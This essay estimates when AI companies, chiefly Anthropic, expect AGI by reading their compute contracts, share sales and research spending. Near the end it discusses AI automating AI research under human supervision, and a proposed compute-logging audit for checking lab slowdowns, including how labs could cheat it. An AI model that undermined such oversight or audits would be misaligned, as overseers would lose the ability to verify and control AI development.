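The same calculation applies to a catastrophe that makes the chips worthless. If the chips would otherwise be worth 10, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed 75% to push *W* below 2.5. If they would be worth only 4, it has to exceed 37.5%. This calculation counts only the company's money. People who thought their own spending made a catastrophe more likely could have a much stronger reason to invest less.

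### What AI does to interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that expecting transformative AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, whether the AI turns out well or badly. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If they fear that AI will kill everyone, they also have less reason to save, because they may not live to spend the money. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money.

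A common textbook formula shows the size of the effect:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (dislike of uneven consumption × growth rate).

Suppose impatience is 1% and the dislike of uneven consumption is 1. If people expect 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if they expect 10% growth instead, or to 8% if they still expect 2% growth but also a 5% chance of extinction each year.

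Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Their academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), develops the same argument with standard theories of asset prices.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can mean new goods as well as more of today's. If people expect AI to soon produce a treatment that adds 30 healthy years to their lives, they may save more now to afford it, which would push interest rates down. Low rates are therefore weaker evidence against transformative AI than the formula suggests.

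Higher rates reduce investment because each project has to earn more. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the possibility of further AI booms would raise the risk-free rate by only about half a percentage point, but the extra return shareholders demand for risk by about 3 points. If the chip owner's required return rose by the full 3.5 points, a chip in a world without AI would be worth 2.3 instead of 2.5, a fall of 8%. The value of a building that depreciates 3% a year would fall by 16%, because more of its earnings come far in the future.

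These higher rates also raise the value of *W* above which expecting AI increases investment. If AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, *W* has to be above about 3.4 instead of 2.5. If the chance is 4%, *W* has to be above 4.7, because the company pays the higher rate from the start and probably waits decades for the benefit.

But interest rates depend on what the whole market expects. A company that expects transformative AI when most investors don't can borrow at the low rates set by sceptics. This gives it a reason to invest more, at least until other investors come to agree.

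### What low spending by a believer would mean

The effect of belief on investment depends on how these conditions combine. The table uses the formula for *W* and keeps today's interest rates.

| After AI arrives | Chip earns each year | Company keeps | Return plus depreciation | *W* | Expecting AI makes the company buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips stay scarce and taxes are low | 5 | 80% | 50% | 8.0 | More |
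| The same, but with a 50% chance of a catastrophe | 5 or nothing | 80% | 50% | 4.0 | More |
| Chips stay scarce but the government takes most of the profit | 5 | 20% | 50% | 2.0 | Fewer |
| Demand doubles but new chips improve very quickly | 2 | 80% | 90% | 1.8 | Fewer |
| Chips become plentiful | 1 | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | Fewer |

Data centers take a long time to build, so chips would probably stay scarce for at least a year after transformative AI arrived. A company that owned its chips, or had leased them at a fixed price, would then gain a lot unless competitors or the government took most of the profit. Expecting transformative AI should therefore lead most companies to spend more on compute, though not always this year.

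A company that expects transformative AI may still spend little because it expects to lose the profits, expects much better chips soon, can't raise the money, or thinks moving fast is dangerous. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, 机器之心 reports. Given Amodei's short timelines, the delay can't sensibly be read as doubt about transformative AI. However, it only postponed a training run and didn't cancel any chip orders.

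This possibility makes low spending weaker evidence of doubt. In the earlier example, a company with short timelines had a 90% chance of spending on today's scale, and any other company had a 60% chance. An observer who started with a 30% probability that a company had short timelines would lower it to 10% on seeing the company spend less. Suppose instead that one in five companies with short timelines expects *W* to be below 2.5, and that each of those companies has only a 30% chance of spending on today's scale. Lower spending would then reduce the observer's probability only to 19%, and spending on today's scale would raise it to 36% instead of 39%.

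## Which investments would tell short AGI expectations from long ones?

The three companies each spent $100 billion on chips, but A expected AGI in 2028, B in 2040 and C never. A expected the chips to produce most of their value in 2029 and 2030, while C expected most of it sooner, so a choice between earlier and later payment would distinguish A from C.

Suppose an investor offers each company $50 billion today for everything its chips will earn in 2029 and 2030. At the same 15% return as before, those earnings are worth $64 billion to A, $43 billion to B and $31 billion to C, so A refuses while B and C accept.

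The offer works as a test only because the companies are otherwise alike. If B expected to earn $41 billion a year instead of $35 billion, the two years would be worth just over $50 billion to it, and it would refuse too. If A urgently needed cash to pay a lender or keep up with a rival, it might accept. A choice therefore helps tell short AGI expectations from long ones when it would make money under one expected date and lose money under another, with demand, financing and competition the same.

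Real companies rarely get such a clean offer, but some of their choices depend more on when they expect AGI than their total spending does. The table lists six of these choices. Short expectations mean AGI within five years, and long expectations mean later or never. A likelihood ratio above 1 favours short expectations. The ratios are the author's rough judgements, not measurements, and they assume the observer knows nothing else about the company.

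| Choice | With short expectations | With long expectations | Best rival explanation | Likelihood ratio (author's judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing compute contracts that run far past 2030 | Less likely, unless compute stays scarce after AGI | More likely, to get a lower price | Suppliers and lenders insist on long terms | 0.9 |
| Paying a large premium for faster delivery | Likely, to have capacity before AGI arrives | Likely only if customers are waiting | Customers are waiting | 1.3 |
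| Favouring chips over buildings and power | Somewhat more likely | Somewhat less likely | Someone else owns the buildings | 1.1 |
| Turning away paying customers to do research | Fairly likely | Unlikely | The next ordinary product needs the research | 2 |
| Selling a lot of equity and holding the cash | Less likely, because the shares seem cheap | More likely | The company fears running out of money | 0.8 |
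| Buying protection against AGI arriving late | Likely only if the company is unsure | More likely | Protection is cheap, or lenders require it | 0.7 |

### Anthropic's payments until 2045

A company that expects AGI by 2029 would struggle to predict its needs in 2040, so it might avoid committing to payments that far ahead. By this reasoning, Anthropic seems to expect AGI to take a long time. The schedule below is based on the November 10 amendment to its prospectus, as reported by EconoTimes.

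| Period | Due, $ billions | Average per year, $ billions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| After 2030, nearly all of it by 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

The first two rows add up to $451.6 billion, so about half of the $900.9 billion total falls due after 2030. Yet Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw at least a 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

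Clark's forecast and the schedule are compatible, partly because Anthropic doesn't choose the length of its contracts alone. Lenders who pay for a data center want years of promised rent, and a power company may want a contract lasting decades before it builds a plant. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a $417 billion group of Anthropic's deals has terms of one to 20 years. The three cloud spending minimums end by 2036 and the known chip leases last five years, so much of what Anthropic owes in the 2040s is probably for buildings and power.

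Compute may also stay valuable after AGI arrives. Suppose a supplier offers the same capacity for $10 billion a year over five years or $8 billion a year over 15. Ignoring interest, the longer contract saves $10 billion in the first five years and costs $80 billion over the next ten. It is the better deal if the company expects the capacity to be worth more than $7 billion a year during those ten years.

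A company that expects AGI to take a long time might put the figure at $7.5 billion and sign the long contract. One that expects AGI in 2028, followed by a lasting shortage of compute, might put it at $20 billion and also sign. Only a company that expects AGI and then a glut of better chips would choose five years, because it might put the figure at $2 billion. Signing the long contract is good evidence that a company expects to want compute in the 2030s, but so do many people who expect AGI before then.

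The drop from $117 billion a year to $30 billion isn't informative either. Companies usually sign contracts for the near future first, and Anthropic still has years to order more for the 2030s.

### Paying for speed

A company can be in a hurry for compute without expecting AGI soon, so Anthropic's $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter doesn't necessarily mean it thinks it has little time. Suppose the chips that A, B and C ordered arrived a year late and still wore out at the end of 2030. A would lose its first year's earnings of $20 billion, B would lose $35 billion and C would lose $45 billion. C would pay the most to avoid the delay, even though it never expects AGI, because its best year comes first.

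By Rijo's figures, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, so unmet customer demand could easily explain the premium. A premium would be better evidence of short AGI expectations if the chips went to research. The same is true if a company paid extra to have capacity in 2028 instead of 2029, but not in 2027 instead of 2028, because ordinary demand wouldn't make one particular year so important.

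### Chips or buildings

A company that doubts it can predict anything beyond 2031 should prefer assets that pay back quickly. At a 15% required return, a chip that loses a quarter of its value each year provides 88% of its value in the first five years, while a building that loses 3% a year provides 57%. The company would therefore lean towards chips, but only slightly, since even the building provides more than half of its value in that time. If it expected AGI to need enormous amounts of electricity, it might prefer sites with power instead.

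Who owns the buildings also affects what a company's accounts show. Forlini describes Anthropic Direct, a new programme in which outside partners secure the property, power and facilities. Anthropic leases the compute from them for five years, at a cost of $125.2 billion before interest. Under this arrangement, its commitments would lean towards short-lived equipment even if its executives expected AGI in 2050.

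### Research before revenue

Every AI lab pays for research, but whether a lab will turn away paying customers to free up chips for it depends on how soon it expects the research to pay off. Suppose this costs $50 billion of profit now, and the research will eventually bring in $100 billion. At a 15% annual return, that $100 billion is worth $57 billion today if it arrives in four years, but only $25 billion if it arrives in ten. The lab would go ahead only if it expected the payoff fairly soon.

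Published accounts disagree about how Anthropic splits its compute, but in both, research took most of it. Kahn's figures put research at four-fifths of the compute cost in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the whole compute bill at $8.9 billion, less than Kahn's figure for research alone, and estimates that less than a third of that total went to serving customers.

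Less than a third of the $8.9 billion, or under $3 billion, went to compute that served customers. Anthropic's revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, so each dollar of that compute brought in more than $5. If Anthropic had enough customers waiting, it could have earned a great deal by moving chips from research to serving them, so keeping the chips in research suggests that it expected the research to be worth even more.

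However, the next customer may be worth much less than the average one, and a lab that stopped doing research would soon lose its customers to competitors with better models. Research that improves next year's coding assistant pays off quickly without AGI. The ratio of 2 in the table applies to a company that knowingly gives up sales for research, and the published figures don't establish that Anthropic did this.

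### Selling shares and keeping cash

A company that expects AGI soon should be reluctant to sell its shares to investors who don't. Suppose an executive thinks Anthropic's shares will be worth $300 each if AGI arrives by 2031 and $50 if it doesn't. At the offering price of $83, the executive should consider the shares cheap if they think AGI by 2031 is more than 13% likely.

An executive who gives it a 50% chance would value each share at $175. Selling one for $83 would make sense only if each dollar raised were worth more than $2.11 to the existing owners. The money could be worth that much if it kept the company out of bankruptcy.

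Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78, EconoTimes reports, but offered 980 million at $83. A company trying to give up as little ownership as possible would have responded to the higher price by selling fewer shares. Selling more is slight evidence against very short AGI expectations, but Anthropic also had large payments due within a year. Existing shareholders were selling too, according to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, and they may simply have wanted cash.

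Holding cash is just as ambiguous. Before the offering, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's count. A company convinced that AGI was two years away might have spent more of that money on compute, if more was available, or it might have saved the money to survive in case AGI took four years.

### Insurance against a late arrival

Suppose a company can pay $5 billion for the right to leave a contract, and leaving would save it $40 billion if AGI came late. The right is worth buying if the chance that AGI comes late is above 12.5%. Amodei would buy it at his stated 50/50 odds, and so would nearly everyone who expects AGI later than he does.

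Buying protection therefore rules out little except near-certainty that AGI will come soon. Refusing it is much more informative. If a company turned down cheap protection on a very large contract, that might justify a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of short expectations, but such refusals rarely become public.

Kahn reports that Anthropic has increasingly tried to move businesses into non-cancelable, multi-year contracts with minimum payments in exchange for lower prices. Anthropic would have less reason to offer discounts for this protection if it were sure that its AI would be worth ten times as much in two years. But many software companies sell this way, and Anthropic needs some way to match its own long commitments.

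### The plan to use AI to build AI

Anthropic's statements about its research are more direct evidence of when it expects AGI than its contracts are. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is "closing the loop", and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the same phrase for a future in which AI agents can build and train models on their own. Its timeline dates this stage "20XX?", and the company adds, "We are not there yet".

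The prospectus became bolder as Anthropic revised it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of a paragraph about the pace of research:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened once, and added its warning that it may "imminently" meet a threshold in its safety policy.
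- On November 10, it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees or expects two years of normal progress in one year, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

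METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled supports the claim about speed. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the comparison is with March 2024 to October 2025, and that the team wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or three. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

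None of this gives a date for AGI. If the pace of progress doubles and stays there, someone who expected AGI in 20 years should now expect it in ten. If each improvement speeds up the next, the wait could be far shorter, and Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's determination requires some expectation of further acceleration, so it is better evidence of short AGI expectations than the payment schedule is. But the company hasn't said how much acceleration it expects or when.

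The safety policy's second route to the threshold is closer to AGI. It requires a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In early November, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to this.

The company may also choose not to fully automate AI development. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, translates a passage in which Anthropic says it doesn't intend to let Claude design and improve frontier models without meaningful human supervision, even if that becomes possible.

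Spending could help settle whether Anthropic is acting on the plan. If AI is making its researchers much more productive, Tadepalli's argument implies that research compute should grow faster than sales, even while customers are waiting. Forlini's figures put Anthropic's compute costs at $5.6 billion in the second quarter, and Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts them at nearly $10 billion in the third. That is a rise of more than 70%, compared with 47% for revenue. The faster growth in compute costs fits the plan, but some of the increase came from the high price of short-term compute, and the totals don't show how much went to research.

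AI should also do a growing share of the research. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that AI-driven work used about 12% of the company's research compute in one week of July. If that share rose to 50% by mid-2027 while Anthropic was still short of compute for customers, it would be strong evidence that the company believes its prospectus.

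### Combining the tests

An observer can multiply likelihood ratios only if each one measures what a new observation adds to the earlier ones. Suppose a company turns customers away to do research, and this observation has a ratio of 2. It raises the probability that the company has short expectations from 30% to 46%. The company also pays a premium for fast delivery, which has a ratio of 1.3 on its own. Multiplying the two ratios would raise the probability to 53%, but this is correct only if the premium still has a ratio of 1.3 once the observer knows about the first choice.

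But a shortage of compute leads to both choices. Among companies that turn customers away because they lack compute, perhaps 90% of those that expect AGI soon and 85% of the others would pay the premium. The second ratio is then only 90/85, or 1.06, and the probability rises to 48%.

The other tests overlap too. Suppliers' terms affect both the length of contracts and the split between chips and buildings. Fear of running out of money can lead a company both to sell shares and to buy protection. A cautious observer would count each pair once, using the ratio further from 1.

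For Anthropic, the ratios are 0.9 for its long contracts and 0.7 for its protection against weak demand. If it gave up sales for research, the third ratio is 2, and the product of 1.26 raises the probability from 30% to 35%. If it paid a premium only to serve waiting customers, the third ratio is at most 1.3, and the probability falls to 26% or lower. Even with six tests, Anthropic's investments barely change the estimate, and different judgements about the ratios could change whether it rises or falls.

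### Comparing companies, and before with after

Comparisons are usually more informative than totals because they remove the effect of shared causes. Suppose two labs each plan to use 40 units of compute for research. One then gets a striking result from research done by AI and keeps it secret. Six months later, that lab plans to use 70 units and the other plans to use 50. Cheaper chips or more generous investors would have affected both labs, so they probably explain about 10 units of the first lab's increase. The other 20 are a rough measure of how much the result changed its expectations.

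Growth in compute spending is a less reliable sign of when a company expects AGI. This spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI (You). But Anthropic's revenue has also been growing faster, so the gap needn't mean that its executives expect AGI sooner.

Following one company over a short period removes the influence of things that change slowly, such as its founders' appetite for risk. For example, Anthropic's filings show that between November 2 and November 10, it went from expecting to meet its threshold soon to declaring that it had met it. Over the same period, its reported commitments rose 0.6%, from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion. Data center contracts take much longer than eight days to negotiate, so its 2027 orders will be a better test, after allowing for the cash from its share offering.

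### What companies could disclose

Disclosing cancellation terms would be the easiest improvement, because companies already know them. InterCapital, an investment website, included the full $45 billion of the original SpaceX contract in its total of about $145 billion for Anthropic's compute commitments, even though the contract had an exit clause. A company could publish both the full amount of its commitments and the least it would owe each year if it left every contract at the first opportunity. It could also state which side asked for each exit clause.

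Internal demand scenarios would be more revealing. If a company published its 10th-percentile, median and 90th-percentile forecasts of demand for each year to 2031, outsiders could tell an optimistic company that invests cautiously from a sceptical one that invests boldly. They would learn more about when the company expects AGI if it also gave, for each year, the probability that AI would be doing most of its research by then. Anthropic has forecasts of how future models will perform, but it redacted them from METR's public assessment on the grounds that confidential information could help other developers. A company could reduce that problem by publishing its forecasts after two years, which would also show how accurate they had been.

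The third useful disclosure is how much compute goes to each use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this, along with the share of research that AI performs and how well people oversee that work. The company has released a first snapshot and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. But the snapshot covers only one week, so it can't show a trend, and labs could classify the same work differently.

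In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more detailed system for checking whether labs have slowed down. Each company would log the chip-hours used by every job, with details such as the user, model and data, and publish the totals by type of use. In their illustration, a lab uses 66% of its compute for research on new capabilities normally, and 20% during a slowdown. They argue that a company could cheat the basic version, but that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company cheated. Quarterly figures of that quality would show whether a lab short of compute was giving more of it to customers or to research.
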